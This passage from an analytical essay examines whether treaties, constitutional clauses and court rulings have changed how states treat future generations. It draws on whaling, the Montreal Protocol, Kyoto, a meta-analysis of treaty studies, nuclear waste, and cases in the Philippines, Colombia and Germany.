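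The principle can then constrain the speaker. A minister who cuts pensions "for our grandchildren" will face awkward questions about borrowing to subsidise petrol in the same budget. Some ministers will drop the subsidy to avoid looking hypocritical, and others will find a better justification for it. The pressure depends on some listeners sincerely caring about the public interest. As Elster points out, if nobody did, nobody would gain by appealing to it.

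The 1787 debates on the US Constitution included an appeal to posterity. Elbridge Gerry wanted to limit the number of new western states so that they could never outnumber the Atlantic ones. Roger Sherman replied that the delegates were providing for "our children and our grand Children", who might well live in the West. The finished Constitution set no such limit. Elster classes Sherman's argument as an appeal to family interest, and contrasts it with George Mason's view that fairness required equal treatment even for states that did not yet exist. It is unclear from the debate which argument, if either, changed a vote.

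Public pressure changed votes in the French assembly of 1789. Radicals insisted on roll calls, which let them circulate the names of their opponents in Paris, and some delegates voted against their convictions out of fear. Pressure of this kind can therefore change what people do without changing what they believe, but it can serve a bad cause as easily as a good one. The delegates to the American Constitutional Convention met in secret. James Madison later explained that members who had committed themselves in public would have felt obliged to stand by their first opinions. Publicity likewise makes it harder for a minister to abandon a promise to future generations, even a foolish one.

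### The planetary trust

People are easier to persuade with an argument they already half accept. The American international lawyer Edith Brown Weiss offered one in *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989) by comparing the Earth to property held in trust. An ordinary trustee might look after a house for a child who will inherit it. In Brown Weiss's planetary trust, every generation is both beneficiary and trustee, so it may use what earlier generations left but must look after it for later ones.

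Brown Weiss derives three duties from this. Conservation of options means keeping enough natural and cultural variety for later people to solve their own problems. Conservation of quality means passing the planet on in no worse condition than one received it. Conservation of access means giving everyone now alive fair use of the inheritance. The last duty partly answers Humphreys's charge that talk of the unborn distracts from the living poor, since a rich generation that neglected its own poor would be breaking the trust.

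Brown Weiss also explains how people who do not exist can hold rights, a question that troubled UNESCO's experts in the 1990s. She gives the rights to generations as groups and argues, in a passage that Boston and Stuart quote, that the interests at stake do not "depend upon knowing the kinds of individuals that may exist".

The planetary trust cannot be enforced like an ordinary trust. A court can remove a trustee who sells a child's house and keeps the money, but it cannot remove a generation as trustee. Unless states give courts or officials some of the power that courts have over ordinary trustees, the planetary trust can influence conduct only by persuasion.

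### Can "give it time" excuse any failure?

The main objection to the persuasion view is that its supporters can explain away every disappointment. If a norm has changed nothing after twenty years, they can say it has not yet reached its tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that scholars cannot specify in advance where or when a norm will tip, and that many norms never do. Chayes and Chayes expect human rights treaties to bring behaviour closer to their ideals over "perhaps a long time". They also say that nobody can empirically verify how well states comply with their agreements in general, and they treat the tendency to comply as a working assumption.

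Suffrage took eighty-two years to reach its tipping point. A defender of the 1972 Stockholm declaration could argue that it might likewise need until 2054. For many future-generation norms, waiting that long would do harm, because waste would keep leaking and species would keep disappearing.

Defenders reply that the theory predicts signs researchers can look for long before conduct fully changes. Finnemore and Sikkink measure a norm's strength separately from behaviour, by studying how governments justify themselves. When the United States explained why it needed to keep land mines in Korea, it showed that it recognised a norm that made an explanation necessary. If a norm is gaining strength, more governments should offer such excuses, and other governments should accept fewer of them. States should begin to adopt the norm without campaigns at home. Vague duties should also become precise,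 as they did for the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required little more than cooperation, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 required states to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, and by 1990 the members had agreed to end that use altogether.

This reply makes the persuasion view testable only if its supporters say beforehand which signs they expect and by when. They should also give less weight to excuses than to decisions that require sacrifice. By Finnemore and Sikkink's standard, the UN's excuses for not appointing its envoy are evidence that the norm exists, yet the post is still empty. If a norm produces only better excuses for several decades, the sceptics' account of it is the stronger one.

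### Six questions that divide the views

The two views often work together. Voters may first come to care about a problem and then demand a law with penalties. But in that case the law's apparent success may partly reflect concern that was already there, which is the selection effect again. The disagreement between the sceptics and both groups of defenders comes down to six questions:

1. Would it have happened anyway? Sceptics expect the apparent effect of a treaty to shrink once researchers allow for what its members already planned. Defenders expect some of it to remain, either where breaches are costly or where the norm has had time to spread.
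2. Can anyone enforce it? A constitutional duty to the unborn has force only if somebody can bring a case, a judge will rule on it and the government obeys.
3. Do the bodies survive? Offices that speak for future generations could supply the missing living enforcer, but only if governments let them keep their powers.
4. Does publishing a figure suffice, or is a binding rule needed? The persuasion view gives some hope that governments will borrow less once everyone can see the bill they are leaving to later taxpayers. The enforcement view implies that they will need a legal limit.
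5. Can norms hold without a state? If communities have protected forests or fisheries for generations through custom alone, official penalties are not always necessary.
6. Does concern for future people reach costly choices? Persuasion can achieve little if people readily endorse the interests of the unborn and then refuse to give anything up for them.

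## Treaties: would states have acted the same without them?

The whaling convention is one of the oldest treaties with a future-generation norm, so its members have had eighty years to act on it. Fifteen governments, including the Soviet Union, signed the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) in Washington. In the preamble they recognised an interest in "safeguarding for future generations the great natural resources represented by the whale stocks". They also meant to go on hunting, and noted a few lines later that larger stocks would permit larger catches. Japan's whaling industry still emphasises hunting, and its page *International Whaling Commission* describes the convention's aims as conservation and the orderly development of whaling.

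### Whaling after 1946

The members created the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which set a yearly limit for the Antarctic, where most of the hunting took place. Until 1972 the commission counted the catch in "blue whale units". One blue whale equalled two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. A single limit, at first 16,000 units, covered all these species and all fleets, so each fleet raced to kill as many whales as it could before the others used up the limit. A crew that came across a rare blue whale had a strong reason to shoot it, because one chase brought in as much as six sei whales. The commission had no power to divide the limit among countries, and any member could exempt itself from a new rule by objecting within ninety days.

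Biologists who later reconstructed the world catch of large whales put it at a little over 200,000 in the 1940s, when the war kept many fleets in port. The catch rose to about 500,000 in the 1950s and about 700,000 in the 1960s, the highest of any decade that century, then fell to between 300,000 and 400,000 in the 1970s and below 100,000 in the 1980s. The number of Antarctic blue whales fell from perhaps 240,000 before industrial whaling to a few hundred by the early 1970s.

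Soviet fleets killed roughly 530,000 whales after the Second World War and left about 180,000 of them out of their reports to the International Whaling Commission. In the Southern Hemisphere, they killed more than 48,000 humpbacks but reported only 2,710. These false reports made one of the largest whaling states look compliant while it was breaking the rules. Biologists from the former Soviet Union began to reveal the true figures in late 1993, after Chayes and Chayes had cited whaling as a case of full compliance earlier that year.

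The catch was falling well before the commission banned commercial whaling. By the mid-1960s Britain and the Netherlands had given up Antarctic whaling because too few whales remained to pay for the voyages, and manufacturers could make margarine and soap from vegetable oils. In 1972 the UN conference at Stockholm, which also adopted the declaration on present and future generations, called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. The commission refused, but that year it started a scheme to place foreign observers with whaling fleets, which made concealment much harder. Over the next decade many states with no whaling industry joined, and in 1982 they had the votes to pass a moratorium, by 25 to 7, which took effect from the 1985–86 season.

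Most of the states in that majority gave up nothing under the moratorium. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did have something to lose, and all four objected. Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to shut Japanese boats out of US fishing grounds. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan left the convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling too.

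For its first quarter-century, the promise to future generations produced a text and a procedure, but the decisions went against it. It may still have helped, since fleets with no limit at all might have killed the whales faster, and campaigners in the 1970s could quote the preamble. But the preamble had been there throughout the slaughter. Scarcity, cheaper oils, observers, new voters and an American threat came later, so they fit the timing of the change in states' behaviour much better.

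### The Montreal Protocol

Neither the Montreal Protocol of 1987 nor the Vienna Convention of 1985, on which it builds, contains the words "future generations". Governments wrote instead of protecting human health and the environment. Yet the protocol's members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to its Ozone Secretariat. The whaling treaty was less successful, although its preamble does mention future generations.

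The negotiators may still have considered later people. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that unchecked ozone loss would cause more than 3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans then alive or born before 2075. But many of those people were voters or voters' children, so protecting them took less generosity towards the unborn than sealing away nuclear waste does.

Governments also had commercial reasons to join. Members had to stop buying the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later to stop selling to them. They also had to stop importing listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, from non-members. A state that stayed out therefore lost trading partners each time another state joined, and a manufacturer could not escape the rules by moving to a non-member and exporting from there.

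Poorer countries received ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to help these countries pay for the change. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the members settled on $695 million for 2027–2029, of which $360 million is new money and the rest carries over from earlier years. They failed to agree on new atmospheric monitoring stations or stronger measures against illegal trade.

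Companies could also make money from the change. The firms that produced CFCs, the best-known ozone-destroying chemicals, could sell substitutes to the same customers. In 1988 the largest of these firms, DuPont, announced that it would stop making CFCs. The first substitutes, HCFCs, still did some damage to ozone. Their successors, HFCs, do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, as the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) explains. In 2016 the members agreed to cut HFCs too.

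All of this makes it plausible that states cut CFCs because it suited them. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, argued that the cuts of the late 1980s are consistent with states acting independently, each in its own interest. A simple version of the theory shows what is at stake. Suppose that each unit of CFCs cut anywhere is worth b to every state, and that cutting q units costs a state cq²/2. A state that considers only itself cuts until the next unit costs what it is worth at home, so that

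cq = b, or q = b/c

If n identical states cooperate, each also counts the benefit to the others and cuts nb/c, instead of the b/c it would cut alone. With ten states, each cut is ten times larger. A treaty that required only b/c would be what Downs and colleagues call shallow, because states would cut that much without it.

If richer states value protection more, the theory predicts that they will cut emissions more even without cooperating. Murdoch and Sandler found this pattern, with cuts rising almost in proportion to national income. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, objected that their emission figures were largely estimates used to fill gaps in the record. These figures showed larger cuts than countries had reported to the UN's environment programme, and the gap-filling method alone seemed to create the link with income. When Wagner repeated the analysis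 with the UN figures, the pattern did not hold.

Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers could respond only to the information available at the time, which was the dataset they had used. This is a fair point about what governments believed about one another, but a less convincing defence of the measured cuts, because a country's actual cuts do not depend on what anyone believed. Other economists have also found more cooperation than Murdoch and Sandler did. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected CFC emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the Protocol had a real effect. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, studied which states ratified the Protocol, and rejected the hypothesis that states were free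 riding, or leaving the effort to others.

Even if Murdoch and Sandler were right, their result covers only the early cuts. It doesn't explain why states went on to eliminate nearly all of these chemicals, or why poor countries with little to gain on this theory followed. Researchers have no comparison group for the later period because every state has ratified the Protocol. But one episode suggests that the Protocol still restrains people. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which members had agreed to end worldwide by 2010, were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions dropped soon after the news came out.

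The change is restoring the ozone layer, though slowly. The 2022 scientific assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full text of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year. A strong polar vortex made the 2026 Antarctic hole the largest in a decade, but a NASA veteran quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) calculates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 levels.

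The treaty's members exempted chemicals that factories use up in making other products, on the assumption that only 0.5% would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that more does. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports the paper's figures: about 3.6% escapes, this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and at current rates the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes could come seven years later. States and firms expanded the uses the treaty exempts while cutting those it controls, as one would expect if the rules influenced them more than a general concern for the future did.

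### Article 3(1) and the Kyoto Protocol

In Article 3(1) of the 1992 climate convention, governments named future generations in a principle worded with "should". The Kyoto Protocol, whose preamble refers to Article 3, followed five years later. Under it, 37 industrialised countries and the European Union accepted binding targets to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of 5.2% below the 1990 level over 2008–2012.

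Economists have tried to find out whether these countries emitted less than they would have without targets. Their estimates provide almost no evidence about the effect of the clause on future generations, Article 3(1), because the comparison group includes China, India and the United States, which had also accepted it. If the clause had lowered emissions everywhere by the same amount, none of the studies would detect it.

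Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, compared 40 countries before and after most of those with Kyoto targets ratified the protocol, using averages for 1997–2000 and 2004–2007. To deal with the selection effect, they needed something that predicts whether a country took on a Kyoto target but does not itself affect emissions. They chose membership of the International Criminal Court, because countries that joined the court also tended to accept Kyoto targets, and prosecuting war crimes does not affect emissions.

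They found that Kyoto lowered domestic emissions by about 7%. But they also calculated each country's carbon footprint, which counts the emissions behind everything its residents consume or invest in:

footprint = domestic emissions + emissions embodied in net imports

Suppose a country emits 100 units at home and its net imports account for another 20, for a footprint of 120. A steelworks then moves abroad and sells the same steel back. Domestic emissions fall to 93 and net imports rise to 27, so the footprint is still 120. Economists call this carbon leakage. Aichele and Felbermayr found that Kyoto had not reduced footprints and had raised the ratio of carbon imports to domestic emissions by about 17 percentage points. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2011), they estimated that the Protocol increased committed countries' carbon imports from uncommitted ones by around 8%. The Montreal Protocol's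 trade rules prevented this kind of shift for CFCs, but Kyoto had no comparable rules for carbon.

Both results depend on court membership being a good stand-in for commitment to Kyoto. Many of the states that stayed out of the court, such as China and India, were industrialising quickly, while many of its members were slow-growing European economies. If membership partly reflects a mature economy, the method reintroduces some of the selection effect it was meant to remove. China also joined the World Trade Organization just as most committed countries were ratifying Kyoto, so it would have sold them more goods even without Kyoto.

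Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, attributed the 7% to faulty comparisons. Emissions in countries without targets had been growing faster for years before Kyoto, so a difference in differences gives the treaty credit for a gap that was already widening, as in the hypothetical treaty in the opening section. Their alternative was the synthetic control method. For each country with a target, they built an artificial twin by averaging places without one, with weights chosen so that the twin's past emissions and economy match the real country's as closely as possible. The estimated effect in year t is then

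effect(t) = Y(t) − [w₁Y₁(t) + w₂Y₂(t) + …]

where Y is the real country's emissions, Y₁, Y₂ and so on are those of the places in the average, and the weights w add up to 1. To see whether a gap could be chance, they ran the same test on 19 places that had no target, and counted a result as significant only if the real country stood out more than all of them.

They did this for 15 large western emitters, building the twins once from other countries and once from American states. They found no lasting reduction in any country. The only significant cut in the main results was Belgium's in 2005, and several countries emitted more than their twins. Using 1997 or 2004 as the starting date, or measuring emissions per unit of GDP, made no real difference.

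Some of the twins built from American states are odd. Portugal's is Nevada alone, and Spain's is 93% Nevada. A large coal power station in Nevada closed at the end of 2005. The next year Spain's emissions jumped from 7% above its twin's to 26% above, probably because of that closure rather than anything in Spain. Almer and Winkler got much the same overall result when they left out Nevada and Delaware, so their main finding still holds, but the large positive gaps shouldn't be read as evidence that Kyoto raised emissions.

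Almer and Winkler's test also has trouble detecting an effect as small as 7%. Even before ratification, the typical mismatch between a country and its American twin ranged from about 2% of emissions for Japan to about 12% for France, so a real 7% cut in France could easily go undetected. Averaging many countries reduces the noise, and Nada Maamoun did so with a related method in *The Kyoto protocol* (2019). She told Climate Foresight, in *Yes, it was a success*, that the ratifying countries as a group emitted about 7% less than they would have without Kyoto. But noise alone does not explain why the studies disagree, because the emissions of Almer and Winkler's 15 countries, taken together, were if anything higher than those of their twins.

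The studies disagree partly because they cover different countries. Aichele and Felbermayr included eastern Europe, where industry had shrunk so much after communism that many governments could meet their Kyoto targets without doing anything. Almer and Winkler left it out. When they tested the effect of the Soviet collapse instead of the treaty, they found that by 2000 Poland's emissions, measured against their 1989 level, were about 42 points below its American twin's. A few such countries could easily distort an average. Kyoto also let rich countries earn credit by paying for cuts in poor ones. This lowers emissions in a comparison group that includes poor countries and hides part of the treaty's effect, which is one reason Almer and Winkler preferred American states.

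Together, the studies support at most a modest cut in domestic emissions, which leakage may have cancelled. Winkler, in Climate Foresight's *No, it wasn’t successful*, doubts that anyone will have a definitive answer but thinks any reductions were minimal. Kyoto's penalty for missing a target was weak. A country had to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period, and Canada avoided this by leaving the Protocol.

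The evidence is better for the European Union's carbon market, which firms could not leave so easily. Firms must hand in a permit for each tonne they emit or pay a fine. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, estimate that the market cut emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes, or 3.8%, between 2008 and 2016. That is almost half of what EU governments had promised under Kyoto. If those governments created the market because of Kyoto, the treaty changed conduct through a law backed by fines. But the estimate compares Europe with and without carbon markets, so it doesn't show what the EU would have done without the treaty.

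### A review of 224 studies

Whaling, ozone and climate may be misleading examples because they are famous. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues tried to gather every quantitative study of what treaties achieve in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that they searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies. Of these, 82 were good enough and detailed enough to combine statistically in a meta-analysis, which covered 53 treaties.

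Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. For the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, maritime affairs and security, the combined results showed no measurable effect in the intended direction. Poirier and Hoffman add in their summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with more child labour. Almost every state has ratified that convention, though, so there are few non-members to compare with.

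Outside trade and finance, an enforcement mechanism was the only design feature associated with better results. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, defines this in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* as a specific sanction or consequence that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no detectable difference. This is discouraging for treaties on future generations, many of which depend on reports and reviews. The study plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had defined enforcement more broadly, listing "naming and shaming" alongside fines, but the finding applies to the narrower published definition.

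Two other results complicate the enforcement view. Trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism, according to Poirier. This may be because trading partners can retaliate whatever the treaty provides, which unborn people cannot do. The measured effects were also larger around the signing of a treaty than after it became law. Hoffman and colleagues think this suggests that negotiation changes what governments regard as normal, which would support the persuasion view. But states may also sign treaties when they have already begun to change course, and this selection effect would produce the same pattern.

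A cut in sulphur emissions and a fall in torture have no common unit, so to pool the studies, Hoffman and colleagues converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A treaty that cut pollution by 2%, with a standard error of 0.5 points, scores 4, while one that cut it by 20%, with a standard error of 10 points, scores only 2. The score therefore measures how clearly a study detected an effect, and a trivial effect can score high. A null result for environmental treaties as a group can combine a success like Montreal with several failures, or reflect too few studies, so it doesn't mean that each treaty failed.

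The combined result also has the faults of the studies it combines. Isaksen (2018) argues that earlier research on European air-pollution treaties did not deal adequately with different trends before the treaty, spillovers to neighbours and early action by future members, the same problems that arose with the hypothetical emissions treaty. The enforcement finding also has a selection problem, because states may agree to sanctions mainly where they already want a treaty to work. This finding is the best general evidence available that sanctions help, but it is a correlation and doesn't isolate treaties that mention future generations.

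### Nuclear waste

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, so most of the people who would benefit from deep burial are not yet born. The 1997 Joint Convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste requires states to take appropriate steps to "aim to avoid imposing undue burdens on future generations" and to strive to avoid predictable impacts on later generations greater than those they allow for their own. A state can comply with both requirements for a long time without building anything. Members write national reports and question one another about them at meetings every three years, but they face no penalty for falling short.

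The countries that have gone furthest toward burying their spent nuclear fuel started well before 1997. In 1983, Finland's government planned to choose a site by 2000 and begin burial around 2020. Parliament approved the site, Onkalo, in 2001, and the company that built the repository began a trial run there, without real spent fuel, in August 2024. In Sweden, a 1977 law required owners of new reactors to show, before loading any fuel, how they would deal with the waste safely. The government approved a repository at Forsmark in 2022, and construction began in January 2025. In both countries, powerful groups that wanted nuclear electricity needed a credible plan for the waste, so pursuing their own interests also helped future generations.

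The Joint Convention probably did little to bring about either repository, though concern for later people may have contributed. In 1995, before the treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency published a principle against leaving undue burdens to future generations, and engineers had long argued that those who use the electricity should deal with the waste. The treaty may have recorded a norm that was already influencing decisions in these countries. That would fit the persuasion view, but it would also mean that signing the treaty added little beyond text and procedure.

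The United States ratified the same convention in 2003. Congress had picked Yucca Mountain in Nevada for a repository in 1987, but the Obama administration halted the project in 2010 after years of opposition from the state, leaving the country without a site for its spent fuel. American law did provide some enforcement. The government had contracted with electricity companies to start collecting their spent fuel in 1998, and when it didn't, they sued and have won more than $10 billion in damages. The money compensates them for storing the fuel themselves, but the waste remains in storage at the surface.

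## Constitutions and courts: can duties to the unborn be enforced?

American electricity companies won damages over nuclear waste because they had contracts with the government. People not yet born have no contract to sue on, so the closest substitute is a constitutional clause, which someone alive has to enforce for them.

### Two in five constitutions

Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler searched every national constitution ever written for references to future generations. They found such references in 81 of the 196 constitutions in force in 2021, or 41% (*The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations*, Verfassungsblog, 2022). Groppi counted a similar number, 76 among the UN's 193 members, at the end of 2022 (*Sustainability and Constitutions*, 2023).

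Before 1990, most constitutional references to future generations were in preambles, alongside liberty, justice and peace. Since then, drafters have increasingly put them in the main articles, with words such as "protect", "needs" and "responsibility", usually in connection with the environment. Most are now state duties, which instruct the government to pursue a goal without giving any particular person a claim against it. Some constitutions go further and refer to the rights of future generations. By Groppi's count, 17 of the 76 constitutions still mention future generations only in the preamble.

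Many countries adopted these clauses when they replaced their whole constitutions, as much of eastern Europe and central Asia did after communism. Araújo and Koessler think that governments there, and in Africa, used this language partly to show that they belonged to the international community. The International Monetary Fund urged Niger to create a constitutional fund for future generations. This fits Meyer and Rowan's theory that organisations adopt structures because outsiders approve of them. A country may therefore have adopted such a clause without planning to act on it, so decoupling may be a bigger danger here than the selection effect.

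Groppi found almost no constitutional clauses on how officials should carry out the duty to future generations, apart from those providing for a few advisory councils and parliamentary committees and, in Hungary, an ombudsman. Tunisia's 2014 constitution was more ambitious and provided for an independent authority for sustainable development and the rights of future generations, which would advise on bills. The authority never started work, and President Kais Saied's 2022 constitution left it out.

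Araújo and Koessler also looked closely at four countries with unusually strong constitutional protections for future generations: Germany, Hungary, Norway and Brazil. They concluded that practice often lags behind the text even in these countries. Norway's Supreme Court held in 2020 that the constitution's environmental article has some legal force, but it set a very high threshold for using it and upheld the government's Arctic oil licences. In Brazil, one Supreme Court justice proposed giving the government 60 days to produce a plan against deforestation, and another then paused the case by asking for more information.

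### Do environmental rights improve the environment?

Four countries are too few to show what such clauses do on average. The closest statistical evidence concerns constitutional rights to a decent environment, which only partly overlap with clauses on future generations. Jeffords and Minkler (*Do Constitutions Matter?*, 2014) found at least one environmental right in 125 of 198 constitutions. They then examined whether countries with such a right do better on Yale University's Environmental Performance Index, which scores countries from 0 to 100 on matters such as forests, fisheries, air pollution and child mortality.

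There is an obvious reason for doubt. Britain, which has no single written constitution, came ninth of 132 countries in 2012, and Iceland came thirteenth without an environmental right. But both are rich, and rich countries can afford sewage works. Jeffords and Minkler therefore estimated an equation of this kind:

score = a + b × right + c × controls + error

Here "right" is 1 if the constitution contained an environmental right in 1999 and 0 otherwise, and the controls include income, the rule of law and population density. The coefficient b is the difference in score associated with having the right. The index uses data from 2000 to 2010, so a high score cannot have caused a clause that already existed in 1999.

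That does not get rid of reverse causation entirely. A country whose voters cared about rivers in 1990 might have written a right in 1995 and still had clean rivers in 2005, which is the selection effect again. Like Aichele and Felbermayr in their study of Kyoto, Jeffords and Minkler therefore used instruments, or variables that predict the right but do not otherwise affect the environment. They chose three:

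- how many other constitutions already had an environmental right when the country wrote its own, since drafters copy from one another
- how many of eight other social and economic rights the constitution contains, such as the right to primary education or to social security in old age
- the age of the constitution or of the environmental clause, whichever is younger

The table gives their estimates of b for 71 countries, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate usually counts as statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error.

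| | Ordinary regression | With instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Without regional controls | 2.7 (1.8) | 6.8 (2.4) |
| With regional controls | 1.4 (2.1) | 6.0 (2.8) |

Jeffords and Minkler found no clear effect of the constitutional right on a country's score in ordinary regressions. Using instrumental variables, they estimated that the right raises the score by 6 or 7 points, which is large given that the standard deviation among these countries is about 10 points. The gain is in the part of the index that covers ecosystems. They found no significant effect on environmental health, which includes child mortality and drinking water.

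It is odd that the estimate grew. If the main problem were that countries that already protect the environment are more likely to adopt the constitutional right, correcting for it should have made the estimate smaller. Perhaps countries with serious pollution are more likely to add the right, or perhaps a yes-or-no variable measures legal protection so crudely that the ordinary regression understates its effect. Another possibility is that the instruments affect the environment through something other than the right.

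All three instruments are open to that suspicion. A country that guarantees social security may simply have a government that intervenes more, including on pollution. Jeffords and Minkler concede that a young country has had less time to pass environmental laws, which would make the age of its constitution an invalid instrument. A country that never adopted an environmental right has no date at which to count earlier ones. If such countries score zero, the first instrument partly measures whether a country has the right at all. The instruments passed a standard statistical test, but that test checks only whether they give consistent results, which instruments with similar flaws can also do.

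Even if the estimate is right, it is weak evidence about duties to the unborn. Jeffords and Minkler also built an index that gives each environmental clause one point for each of seven themes it covers. One theme combines concern for future generations with sustainable development. About 20 of the 125 constitutions also contain a statement that weakens the clause, typically by calling it a guide to policy rather than enforceable law, but the study counts these constitutions like the rest.

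### Rights that somebody is organised to defend

Research on other constitutional rights gives more reason for caution. *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (Chilton and Versteeg, 2016) examines six political rights in 186 countries. It finds that governments respected the rights to form unions and political parties better where the constitution contained them, but it finds no such link for individual rights. The paper's explanation is that a right to unionise creates unions, which have members, money and a strong interest in defending the right, while a right not to be tortured creates no comparable organisation.

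Chilton and Versteeg extended the work to eight rights and 194 countries for a later book, as they explain in *Using Large-N Data to Examine the Effect of Constitutional Rights*. Part of the analysis tracks countries for five years before and after they add a right, and compares them with countries that changed nothing in the same years. Workers' rights improved in countries that added the right to unionise and slowly declined in the others. Adding individual rights such as free speech was followed by little change. Chilton and Versteeg acknowledge that these comparisons cannot establish cause. A five-year window would also miss the effects of a clause that nobody uses for decades.

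Chilton and Versteeg did not study environmental rights or future generations. But if they are right that rights are better protected when organisations defend them, a clause for the unborn should be among the weakest, because the unborn cannot organise. Organisations of living people would have to act for them. Such organisations may not even need independent courts. Chilton and Versteeg argue in *our theory on how rights matter in a nutshell* that governments that want to look law-abiding find it hard to ignore a group that publicises their breaches.

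This suggests asking both who won the famous court cases about future generations and who was still paying for lawyers several years later.

### Oposa v. Factoran

In 1990 more than forty Filipino children, represented by their parents and the lawyer Antonio Oposa, sued Fulgencio Factoran, the environment secretary. They said the government had licensed companies to log 3.9 million hectares when only about 850,000 hectares of old-growth rainforest were left. They wanted the secretary to cancel every timber licence and issue no more. A trial judge dismissed the case, partly because cancelling the licences would interfere with contracts.

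In 1993 the Supreme Court reversed that decision and held that the children could sue for themselves, for others of their generation and for generations to come. The constitutional article it relied on promises the people a "balanced and healthful ecology" but doesn't mention future generations. The judges included them by reasoning that each generation has a duty to preserve nature for the next. They also held that a timber licence is a privilege the state can withdraw, not a contract.

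But the Court did not cancel any licences. It sent the case back for trial and told the children they could add the logging companies as defendants. They never pursued the case. Ten years later, the Philippine legal scholar Dante Gatmaytan called the ruling a Pyrrhic victory because it had not led to a single licence being cancelled. He also argued that the passage on future generations was unnecessary, since the children were alive and could have sued in their own right.

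The number of licences fell steeply, but it had been falling before the judgment, as old licences expired and the government cancelled others for violations. The environment department had already banned logging in old-growth forest from 1992. President Benigno Aquino III stopped logging in all natural forests in 2011, eighteen years after the judgment.

Oposa had a clearer effect on procedure. In 2010 the Supreme Court issued special rules for environmental cases that let any Filipino citizen sue on behalf of "generations yet unborn". Judges elsewhere have also cited Oposa. The case made it easier to bring other cases, which is an achievement, but much less than the children asked for.

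### The Colombian Amazon

The plaintiffs in Colombia got much more from their judges. In 2018, 25 children and young people aged 7 to 25 sued the national government, municipalities and regional environmental authorities over the loss of the Amazon forest. Dejusticia, a Colombian human rights organisation, helped them. According to InforMEA, a UN database of environmental law, the government had already promised to reduce net Amazon deforestation to zero by 2020. The plaintiffs were in effect asking the court to enforce that promise.

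That April the Supreme Court ruled in their favour, recognised the rights of future generations and declared that the Amazon itself has rights. It gave the authorities four or five months, depending on the task, to draw up plans to counter deforestation, update local land-use plans and agree an "intergenerational pact" for the forest.

By July the environment ministry had held five workshops in Amazon towns, according to ESCR-Net (2019), a network of human rights groups. The deadlines then passed with the work unfinished. In November the president issued a directive that assigned tasks to specific agencies. On the ruling's first anniversary, Dejusticia complained that the government had still not complied.

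Official figures put forest loss in the Colombian Amazon at about 144,000 hectares in 2017 and about 109,000 in 2020, the year net loss was supposed to reach zero. Forest loss fell to about 44,000 hectares in 2023, then rose again. AP's *Colombia's deforestation rises slightly as Amazon forest loss holds steady* gives 77,124 hectares for 2024 and 77,805 for 2025. Nationwide, loss grew 5.2% in 2025 to 119,483 hectares, according to El Espectador's *La deforestación en Colombia creció frente a 2024* (2026).

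The Colombian Amazon is losing forest at a little over half the rate of the year before the ruling, but the judges should not get credit for the whole difference. Deforestation had jumped by 44% between 2015 and 2016, when land grabbers and cattle ranchers filled the power vacuum that the FARC guerrillas left in remote forest after making peace. People tend to sue in unusually bad years, which tend to be followed by better ones whatever a court does.

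The low figure for 2023 has another explanation. FARC dissidents who had rejected the peace deal controlled much of the area, and for a while they forbade farmers to clear forest, apparently to gain leverage in talks with the government. When they relaxed the ban, clearing picked up. The dissidents could punish a farmer within a week of clearing, which no court in Bogotá could do. Government ministers have credited conservation payments and cooperation with rural communities.

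The ruling may have contributed to some of those policies, and it still applies. Abelardo de la Espriella, who became president in August 2026, had promised to expand oil and mining and to review his predecessor's environmental policies. If his government keeps the forest programmes because lawyers threaten to enforce the ruling, that would be better evidence of the ruling's influence than anything since 2018.

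### Neubauer and Germany's climate law

Germany's 2019 climate law required emissions to fall 55% below their 1990 level by 2030 and set yearly limits for each sector of the economy, but it left cuts after 2030 largely unspecified. Young people, including the activist Luisa Neubauer, challenged the law in the Constitutional Court. They could cite Article 20a of the constitution, which since 1994 has made the state responsible for protecting the natural foundations of life for future generations.

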